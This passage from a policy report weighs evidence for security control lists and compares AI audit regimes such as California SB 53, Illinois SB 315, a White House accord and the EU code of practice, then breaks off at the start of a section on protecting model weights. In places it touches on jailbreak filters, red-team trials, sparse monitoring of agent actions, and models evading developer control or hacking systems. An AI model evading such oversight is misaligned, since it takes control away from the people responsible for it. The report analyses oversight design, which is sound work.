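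Some evidence suggests that certified firms were already careful. Pye Tait Consulting asked 606 current and former certificate holders to rate, from one to ten, how far they would have put each of the five controls in place anyway. The averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2. The evaluators warn that people tend to rate themselves too favourably in such answers, and one large company admitted that nobody had been monitoring 500 or 600 machines near the end of their life until the scheme drew attention to them. Also, 35 per cent of firms first got a certificate mainly because a government contract required one.

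Selection can also make the controls look worse than they are in a simple comparison, if firms adopt them because criminals have already found those firms easy or attractive targets. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large organisations repeatedly. Those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five controls by the next interview. Of the organisations that had suffered a harmful incident, 57 per cent reported another, while 16 per cent of those that had reported no incident the first time went on to report a harmful one.

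The evaluation doesn't resolve this, because it did not try to count attacks. It included a survey of 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but these could not be matched closely to the certified ones, and most of the questions were about confidence and understanding. When certificate holders were asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8 per cent said yes and 57 per cent said it was too hard to tell.

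St James's Place, a wealth management company, provides somewhat better evidence because it asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, which left less room for careful businesses to select themselves. The NCSC reports that security incidents then fell by about 80 per cent. *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme, quotes the company as crediting the controls. But neither account compares the network with similar businesses that had no such requirement, and St James's Place probably tightened other security measures in the same period.

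Allocating support by lottery would settle most of the question of whether the controls reduce harm, at little cost. IASME mentions a programme that paid for 311 small and vulnerable organisations to reach Cyber Essentials Plus. If 622 suitable organisations had applied, the organisers could have chosen the 311 at random and followed both groups. Suppose five in 100 such organisations normally suffer a serious incident each year. The unsupported group would then have about 16 incidents in a year. If the controls prevent 80 per cent of incidents, the supported group would have about three, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. If they prevent only 20 per cent, the supported group would have 12 or 13, and the organisers would need a much bigger trial to distinguish the effect from chance.

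### Insurers' rankings of single controls

Insurers have a commercial reason to learn which controls matter, and they have the claims data to do it. The insurance broker Marsh asks its clients hundreds of questions about their security. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, combined the answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also included incidents that clients had reported without an insured loss.

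For each control, the analysts divided the share of firms without it that had a claim by the share of firms with it that had a claim. A ratio of two means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have had a claim.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on PCs | 2.92 | 35% |
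| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result surprised the analysts, because most insurers had been asking first about other controls, such as multi-factor login. It is also the least reliable number in the table, because 96 per cent of firms answered yes and the ratio depends on the few that answered no. In a sample of 1,000 firms, 40 would have answered no. If 2 per cent of the other firms had claims, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five claims among those 40. Three claims would give a ratio of 3.75, and six would give 7.5. A firm that lacks a control almost every other firm has is probably weak in other ways too.

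The two rows on fixing flaws support the same conclusion. Fixing critical flaws quickly should prevent more claims than fixing high-severity flaws quickly, because critical flaws are worse, yet the ratio for critical flaws is lower. A likely reason is that half of all firms aim to fix critical flaws within a week, while only the most diligent quarter aim to fix high-severity flaws that fast. If so, the ratio partly measures how diligent a firm is.

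The results for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, were stranger. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring it for remote access but 0.85 for requiring it on administrators' accounts. Taken literally, the 0.85 means that firms would be safer without it on those accounts. Marsh McLennan interprets that figure as no discernible effect and notes that firms requiring multi-factor login everywhere did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Alternatively, the firms with the most to steal may be the first to protect their administrators' accounts.

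The report acknowledges that it treats each control in isolation, although firms that have one tend to have others, and it warns readers not to multiply the ratios together. Marsh McLennan's (2023) announcement was less cautious and promised a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk. The answers also come from firms that wanted insurance and so had a reason to say they had the controls.

Bitsight avoids that last problem by rating companies' security from data it can gather without asking them. *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* presents a Marsh McLennan study that compared Bitsight's data on thousands of organisations with and without incidents and found statistically significant correlations. Companies can't inflate an outside measurement as easily as their answers to a questionnaire, but a well-run company will still score well on everything at once.

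A later Marsh McLennan study gives some indication of how much that matters. According to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*, organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a material incident. Rehearsals can't keep an intruder out, but they may help staff contain a break-in before it becomes material. Other differences between organisations that rehearse and those that don't presumably account for some of the 13 per cent. TechIntelPro reports that, in the same study, organisations with phishing-resistant multi-factor login were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than those with the standard kind. This comparison is more useful because both groups made the effort to install a control. The difference is also much smaller than the 2023 ratios.

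### Breached companies and the card industry's list

The payment-card industry has a longer list of prescribed controls, PCI DSS, and makes a stronger claim for it. After thieves stole card data from Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor that had passed its assessment in 2008, a Visa executive said that no breached company had ever been found to comply with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. Verizon, which investigates such thefts, said the same in 2015 about ten years of its own cases. The retailer Target had passed its assessment in September 2013, a couple of months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its tills.

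Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence for the list, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find a lapse at most companies, breached or not. Verizon's 2015 report found that only 29 per cent of companies still met every requirement less than a year after passing. Such a low figure is unsurprising, since even a company with a 99.5 per cent chance of meeting each of 250 independent requirements would have only a 29 per cent chance of meeting them all (0.995²⁵⁰).

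After a breach, investigators search thoroughly and know where to look. Intruders leave traces in logs that somebody should have read, and their software runs on machines that should have blocked it, so the theft itself tends to show that the company had failed to meet some requirement. Visa and the other card brands could also fine a company more easily for non-compliance, while nobody gained from finding that a company had obeyed the rules and lost the data anyway. These conditions make it very hard to disprove the claim that no compliant company has ever been breached.

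Better evidence would come from assessors who examine breached and unbreached companies' records from the month before the theft without knowing which companies were breached. If the breached companies had missed many more requirements, that would indicate that following the list helps prevent breaches. The comparison would also show which of the 250 requirements matter, since some very likely make no difference.

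### Compulsory password changes

One control stayed on such lists for decades after its reason had gone. In 1985 the American Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* worked out how long a password should last. If an attacker can make *R* guesses a day, the password lasts *L* days and there are *S* possible passwords, the chance that he guesses it in time is

*P* = *L* × *R* / *S*

A random six-character password of lower-case letters and digits is one of about 2.2 billion possibilities. An attacker who types ten guesses a minute at a terminal has a 0.24 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If a rule makes the user change the password every 90 days, the attacker's chance against each password is 0.06 per cent. The rule limits how long each password is exposed, and a stolen password also stops working sooner.

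The attacks later changed. At the 100 billion guesses a second assumed earlier for the payroll company, a thief with a stolen password file and modern hardware can try all 2.2 billion possibilities in about a fiftieth of a second, so it makes no difference whether the password had 90 days or a year left. Meanwhile, the rule had become a standard audit item. An auditor can check the expiry setting in seconds, and 90 days became a familiar limit in company policies and in PCI DSS.

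The rule also assumed that each new password would be as hard to guess as the last. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made users change their passwords every three months. Given one of a user's earlier passwords, they could guess a later one within five attempts for 17 per cent of accounts. With the scrambled password file, their program found 41 per cent of later passwords within a few seconds each. People had changed a digit or moved a symbol, so a thief with last quarter's password could often work out the current one. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) calculated that expiry had a minor benefit at best, even with random passwords.

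Standard-setters responded at different speeds. Britain's security agency advised against forced password changes in 2015. In June 2017 NIST, the American standards institute, advised in its guideline SP 800-63B that systems should not require periodic changes, only a change after evidence of a compromise. The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not". PCI DSS, the card industry's standard, required a change every 90 days until its 2022 edition, so for almost five years a shop that followed NIST's advice on this point failed the card industry's rule. The 2022 edition limits this rule to passwords that are the only proof of identity, and waives it if the firm continuously analyses the security of its accounts.

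This could happen without anyone being foolish, because an auditor risks nothing by continuing to ask for an old control but may have to explain himself after a theft if he drops it. The same conflict has begun over password composition. The 2025 revision forbids systems to require a mixture of character types, but the payroll company's card assessor still checks that its passwords contain both letters and digits.

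### Keeping a list current

Cyber Essentials has so far avoided going out of date by changing its requirements every year, while keeping the same five areas as in 2014. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) describes the latest edition, in force since 27 April. Firms must now switch on multi-factor login wherever a cloud service offers it, and must install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days.

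An up-to-date rule can still suit some organisations badly. Under the current edition of Cyber Essentials, an organisation fails immediately if it hasn't switched on multi-factor login for every user, even where the feature costs extra. In *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk*, Krause draws on his work as an assessor and mentions station control rooms, where staff share terminals across shifts and need information in seconds, and a charity whose shops depend on volunteers who come and go. Both know they need better authentication, and he thinks they can get it by redesigning how people log in. Under the earlier edition, they could pass while they worked out how to do this.

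### Two kinds of order for American pipelines

Pipeline operators had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In May 2021 criminals got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. They used the password of an old remote-access account that had no multi-factor authentication. Their ransomware infected the company's business computers, and Colonial shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution.

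The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines until then. That month it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, and in July it issued a second directive that set specific measures and deadlines. Operators objected that much of the second directive suited office computers better than the machines that run valves and pumps. An office PC can restart overnight to install an update, but a controller on a working pipeline may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and its manufacturer may need to test the update first.

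A year later TSA replaced the list with four outcomes. The operator must separate its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if the office systems are compromised, control who has access, monitor continuously for intruders, and reduce the risks from unpatched systems, starting with the most serious. TSA's head, David Pekoske, explained the change by saying that every company is different.

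The operator describes the controls it has chosen in a plan, with a schedule, and submits the plan to TSA. Once TSA approves the plan, the operator must carry it out, and inspectors can hold it to what it wrote. This turns an outcome-based criterion into something close to a prescriptive one, written for a single firm. The operator must also have a programme for testing whether the measures work. Since 2023 it has had to assess all the measures within each three-year period and exercise at least two objectives of its incident response plan each year, with the people who would carry out that plan.

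TSA has since renewed the pipeline directive, issued similar outcome-based directives for railways in October 2022, and proposed permanent rules for both industries in November 2024. This suggests that TSA finds the approach workable. But there is no comparison group to show whether the directives made pipelines harder to attack, because TSA applied them to all the critical operators at once.

The 2021 list failed where plants differ from one another and from offices. Unlike password expiry, it had not become obsolete, because attackers were still using the same methods a year later. Multi-factor login for remote access, a basic item on any such list, might well have kept the criminals out of Colonial. TSA could perhaps have kept a few fixed rules for the office network and set outcomes only for the pipeline's machinery.

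### How to measure the life of a list for AI

Lists of prescribed controls work best against attacks that are common, easy to carry out and much the same everywhere. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* compares these attacks to a thief trying the front door to see whether it is locked, and locking the door is good advice for nearly everyone. Lists are least effective where equipment varies, where attackers adapt to the rule, or where a control rests on an unwritten assumption. If the 90-day rule for changing passwords had stated that it assumed slow guessing and unrelated passwords, someone would have had an obvious reason to remove it.

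Some controls on AI systems probably go out of date slowly and others quickly. A list of controls for a developer's staff accounts should go out of date slowly, because those accounts need the same protection as anyone else's. A filter that catches known ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous answers may be out of date within months, because people keep inventing new ones. AIUC-1, an AI standard, revises its requirements every quarter, but nobody can judge whether that is often enough without knowing how fast they go out of date.

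A standard-setter could measure how quickly its list of controls goes out of date by repeating what Such and colleagues did. It would freeze a copy of the list on a given date, collect the successful attacks reported in each later quarter, and ask independent assessors what share the frozen list would have stopped. Suppose the share starts at 90 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value every quarter, to 81 and then 73 per cent. A list revised every quarter would never fall far behind. If it were revised only every three years, the old list would stop about 25 per cent of attacks by the end, and auditors would still be issuing clean reports against it. If the share fell by a tenth every year instead, revising the list every year or two would be enough and would spare firms a good deal of disruption.

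The assessors should also estimate how many more attacks would have succeeded without each item. An item that stops nothing on its own for two years may be a useful second line of defence, or it may be as ineffective as the 90-day rule. A small trial would help to decide which, if the developer can switch the safeguard on separately for different groups of test accounts. The developer turns it on for a randomly chosen half of the accounts, hires people to attack all of them, and repeats the trial every quarter with new attackers. This works only if the attacks happen often enough to be counted and developers report the successful ones in enough detail for outsiders to classify them.

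## What AI laws and standards now ask auditors to check

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. American lawmakers have so far avoided writing a list of required safeguards, which they would have to keep current. An auditor can check fairly definitely whether a developer followed its own rules, but few of the new laws, codes and standards make an outsider responsible for judging whether those rules are any good.

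### Safety frameworks under state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk.

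SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A finding that a developer complied with SB 53 therefore doesn't show whether, for example, its models make biased hiring decisions.

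The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. These include how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what mitigations it applies once tests show such a risk. They also include how it secures unreleased models, responds to incidents and uses third parties to test whether mitigations work. The legislature chose the topics but lets the developer decide how to address them. For example, the developer can set a high or low threshold, as long as the framework explains how it defines and assesses that threshold.

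SB 53 therefore turns a commitment criterion into law. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that promises little in its framework faces no penalty for that. California also doesn't require an audit. The developer must disclose how it uses third parties and must state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a "self-described policy commitment".

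Without an auditor, the state needs another way to learn that a developer has broken its commitments. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who saw a colleague skip a test knows more about it than an auditor who visits once a year, but the engineer has to be willing to report it. The offshore workers marked "not required back" show why some people keep quiet even about life-threatening dangers.

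New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to describe their use of third parties but does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### What the Illinois auditor reports on

Illinois's SB 315 requires a third-party audit and is the only American law on frontier models to do so. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with such a requirement, but since 2023 New York City has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor must calculate how selection rates differ by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the city sets no figure that a tool has to reach.

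The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an audit that covers a full year of conduct under the law can't be finished before 2029.

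The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the part of the Act that deals with frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve its compliance
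- the developer's internal controls, in a detailed assessment that includes whether it has given senior staff the power to implement them
- the method of the audit, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest

Nothing on this list requires the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 80 per cent on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, when most independent biologists would have set the threshold at 50 per cent. A new model scores 65 per cent and goes on sale without the safeguards. The auditor finds a published threshold, a test that followed the described method, a decision that matched the result, and a senior manager with the authority to stop the release. The developer has done what it promised, and the Act does not require it to set a sensible threshold.

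An auditor could still try to comment on sufficiency when assessing internal controls, because accountants who assess controls usually consider their design as well as their operation. But a design can only be sufficient for some objective, and here the objective seems to be compliance. Skadden reads the clause as an assessment of "internal controls for compliance". On that reading, the auditor could criticise a developer that has no way of noticing a skipped test, but not one that runs a weak test every time.

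The Act's ban on false statements may reach further. It covers materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models, and the audit has to check compliance with it because it is in the same section. If the developer in the example tells the public that its model offers no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor has to consider whether the 65 per cent score makes that statement misleading. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to claim less.

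A clause about federal law also gives some support for a broader audit. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own only if that regime includes independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Auditing an assessment could mean judging whether it is correct, as well as checking that the developer did it. A court might use this clause to interpret the audit duty broadly, but the duty itself is worded more narrowly.

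The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may have more effect than its drafters expected. The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable, but the developer writes the promises in its own framework. If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", two auditors could easily disagree about whether it kept the promise, and a careful auditor should decline to give an opinion on that question. Such refusals would push developers to make their promises precise, but not to make them strict.

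### Who picks the auditor and who reads the report

The developer and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Illinois General Assembly did not provide for repeat checks by a different auditor or limit how many years the same auditor may serve.

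The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. These limits are understandable because the material may describe how to steal or misuse a model, but they will make it harder for anyone to inspect the auditor's work later. American inspectors read auditors' files and found that many company audits lacked evidence. An auditor who has had to leave the evidence with the developer will have little on file for an inspector to check.

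Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, but may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials may request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. So the public will learn whether the auditor found substantial compliance, but may learn much less about the basis for that finding.

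An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The possible grounds include breaking the framework and failing to have the audit done. The smallest company the Act covers has annual revenue of just over $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be about 0.2 per cent of that. Embarrassment with customers and investors will probably matter more than the fine.

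### How far an audit of adherence can raise confidence

To conclude that a developer is managing its risks well, a reader has to believe that the framework would be enough if the developer followed it, and that the developer does follow it. If a reader is 50 per cent confident of the first and 70 per cent confident of the second, and the two are independent, the reader can be 35 per cent confident of both (0.5 × 0.7).

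A flawless audit of adherence with a clean result raises the reader's confidence in adherence from 70 to 100 per cent and their overall confidence to 50 per cent, the most that any audit of adherence alone can achieve. A flawless audit that found the framework sufficient, without checking adherence, would raise overall confidence to 70 per cent. If the reader thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the framework is sufficient, a clean audit of adherence can raise overall confidence only from 7 to 10 per cent. The value of the Illinois audit therefore depends on what the reader already thinks of the framework.

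This is less damning than it may sound, because outsiders can read a published framework and criticise it. A biologist can object to an 80 per cent threshold, and a journalist can compare it with a rival developer's. But they can't find out whether the developer ran the test, so the auditor checks that. The California Legislature seems to have had a similar division of labour in mind when it declared that it wanted more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

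The arrangement works only if outsiders know which promises were in force. In California and Illinois, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could raise a threshold from 80 to 90 per cent on 1 March, release a model on 10 March that scores 85 per cent, and publish the change on 31 March. The auditor would find that the developer complied with the framework in force on the release date. A useful audit report would list every version in force during the year next to the date of each release, so that readers could spot such a change. Illinois auditors may include that list but are not required to.

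Outsiders with the relevant expertise also need to read the frameworks closely. Otherwise, the audit shows that developers follow their frameworks, but nobody has considered whether those frameworks are enough.

### California's approved verifiers

California has instead concentrated on who may call themselves an AI auditor. Its governor signed two laws on this on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 grew out of the proposal to license private verifiers to secure outcomes set by the government. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered whether a system complied with California law, and the advanced standards whether it went substantially beyond that. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the state's duty to write the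 standards. BSA, a lobby group for software companies, welcomed the change.

The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organisations". An applicant must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The agency looks at the applicant's staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also have a procedure for withdrawing a designation, for instance after misrepresentations in an audit report.

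The scheme therefore no longer includes the government's outcomes, which it originally depended on. The state can still act against a dishonest or incompetent verifier, but it will be harder to act against one that competently applies its own undemanding method. Two designated verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer could hire the one more likely to approve it.

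California's SB 813 lets a verifier assess whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are enough, as well as whether the developer kept its promises. But developers don't have to hire a verifier. Illinois does require an audit, though it need not cover whether the safeguards are enough.

The law gives developers a modest reason to volunteer. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than the partial liability protection in Fathom's plan. It also reduces the damage a lenient verifier could do, because a clean report won't prevent an injured person from winning. The California State Senate called the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release.

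Some comparability between audits may return indirectly. Each verifier must report every year on its standards and methods. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. If the groups settle on a common method for a test, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the agency could favour applicants who use it.

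The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors' conduct. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same state agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Under SB 813, a covered AI audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that could impair their objectivity and must sign a statement that they followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these duties because another board already supervises them.

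The independence rules became looser during drafting. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law's digest mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it.

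Congress may go further than California. DLA Piper reports that two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act" that would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a scheme is feasible.

### The White House accord

The pledge that executives of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is a single page long, and its official name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control and audit:

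- The company has "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team ensures that the controls are operating as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
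- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

"Operating as intended" describes operating effectiveness, and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its monitoring software to check one in every hundred of an AI agent's actions, and the software does so, it is operating as intended. The auditor could point out that this is very little checking, but the accord requires this only if the auditor decides that the control isn't "robust", a word the accord doesn't define.

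The National Law Review lists other matters the signatories left open, including auditors' qualifications, independence and methods, and the publication of their reports. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. They did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

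Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce, by that date, a process for introducing controls that monitor their models. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim for the board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

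The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, but can't give a meaningful opinion until there are standards to judge the company against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will agree on one set of standards, which would give readers a baseline for comparing them. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own, and these would be commitments of the kind that SB 53 already requires.

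In its December statement, the White House described the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, which is broader than the task in the accord. An auditor monitoring model safety would have to consider whether a control is sufficient. The contracts between the companies and their auditors will determine how much of this broader task the auditors take on, and the companies have not promised to publish those contracts.

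Audit firms were among the accord's first critics. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might have helped design the controls under review, or might accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN asks for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because they would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

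Both work for companies that sell assurance, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides the services it discusses. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would favour established firms like theirs over a small group of researchers who are good at breaking AI models but have never applied for accreditation. Desai partly acknowledges this when she writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks. Her complaint about independence is still sound, because the evidence from Gujarat and SOC 2 supports it.

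Her remedies would mostly improve the auditor, but the accord's criterion is as much of a problem. A highly qualified, independent assessor could still truthfully report that the software checks one action in a hundred, as intended.

### The European code and its room for alternatives

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they do this by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta declined to sign.

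As in the American states, each developer writes its own framework, but the European code specifies more of its contents. The developer must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, justify the decision, and hold back a model that exceeds the limit. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, receives the framework and a report on each model.

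At least once a year, the developer must assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. The Illinois audit does not cover adequacy. The code does, but the developer makes the assessment itself. The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

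The code also has a version of the card industry's customised approach. It lists security measures under stated objectives, and a developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. More generally, it allows alternative methods if the developer can show that they are at least as safe. But while a merchant has to convince an assessor, an AI developer only has to explain its choice to the AI Office, which may object later or not at all.

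The AI Office still has considerable power to object. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and recommend fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission could therefore treat a framework as too weak even if the developer has followed every word of it. How often it will do so depends on its staffing and its willingness to confront developers, and there is little evidence yet of either.

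Work on the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has been slower. EN 18286 has been adopted, but a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it.

The AI Act lets developers assess their own conformity for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, so there will often be no outside auditor. Certain biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, mainly where the developer hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. The Joint Research Centre's call for verifiable standards therefore mainly concerns developers who assess themselves and national authorities who investigate products already on sale.

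### Certificates that customers ask for

Most companies that use AI are not frontier developers, and the pressure on them comes from customers who want a certificate. The choice is mainly between certifying the company's management and certifying the product.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. The company chooses its own controls and justifies the choice, much as under ISO 27001. In 2025 ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how to decide the length of an audit.

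These rules should make different certifiers' audits more consistent, and make it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a two-day visit from someone with no experience of machine learning. A better-trained auditor is more likely to notice that a company has rated an obvious risk as negligible, but the rules don't change the criterion for the audit, because the company still decides how much risk it will accept.

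AIUC-1 covers the product and was written for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. It combines mandatory and optional controls with technical tests of the agent. AIUC, the company behind it, also offers insurance for agents, so it has a reason to want a certificate that predicts losses, as well as the usual reason to want many customers.

Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, with new tests every quarter. This combines three of the older approaches. The accountant judges the company's own controls against its commitments, the certificate shows that the company has a common list of controls, and the tests show how the agent behaved. A customer learns more from both documents than from either alone if they cover the same system. If the SOC 2 report covers a company's payroll database and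 the certificate covers its customer-service chatbot, the customer can't learn from either whether the chatbot can get into the database.

Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but a company that updates its agent every week will change it about 13 times between tests. The certificate is then evidence about an earlier version, unless the company's controls ensure that somebody tests important changes before customers get them.

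### The instruments compared

The table sets out what each instrument fixes and who, if anyone, judges whether the controls are enough.

| Instrument | What it fixes | What the firm chooses | Who judges sufficiency | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Ten topics for a published framework | Thresholds and safeguards | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar topics | Thresholds and safeguards | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
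| Illinois SB 315 | The ten topics and a yearly audit | Thresholds, safeguards and auditor | The developer, while the auditor checks adherence | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | How the state approves verifiers | Whether to hire one, and which | The verifier, by methods it proposed | The verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration and conduct | Which registered auditor to hire | Outside the law's subject | The auditor can lose its registration |
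| White House accord | Four layers of control and audit | Controls and auditor, and perhaps the minimum standards | The company, unless its auditor's contract goes further | No legal penalty |
| EU code of practice | Four risks, a process and security objectives | Acceptable risk, and alternatives to listed measures | The developer, then the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Legal requirements, with standards to follow | Most of the measures | Usually the developer, then national authorities | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
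| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | Controls, with reasons for omissions | The company, with some challenge from the certifier | No certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Required controls and tests | Optional controls | AIUC, for the required controls | No certificate |

Illinois could change its entry by also requiring auditors to report whether the developer's framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk below a stated level. The state would then have to set that level. If it left the choice to auditors, each would apply its own level, and developers would have good reason to hire an auditor with a lenient one.

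## A worked example: auditing the protection of a frontier model's weights

A law that requires auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards are enough must also define "enough". Researchers have already done much of the work of defining it for one safeguard, the protection of a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words. The weights of at least one model that was among the most capable of its time have already leaked irreversibly.

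### Five levels defined by the attacker

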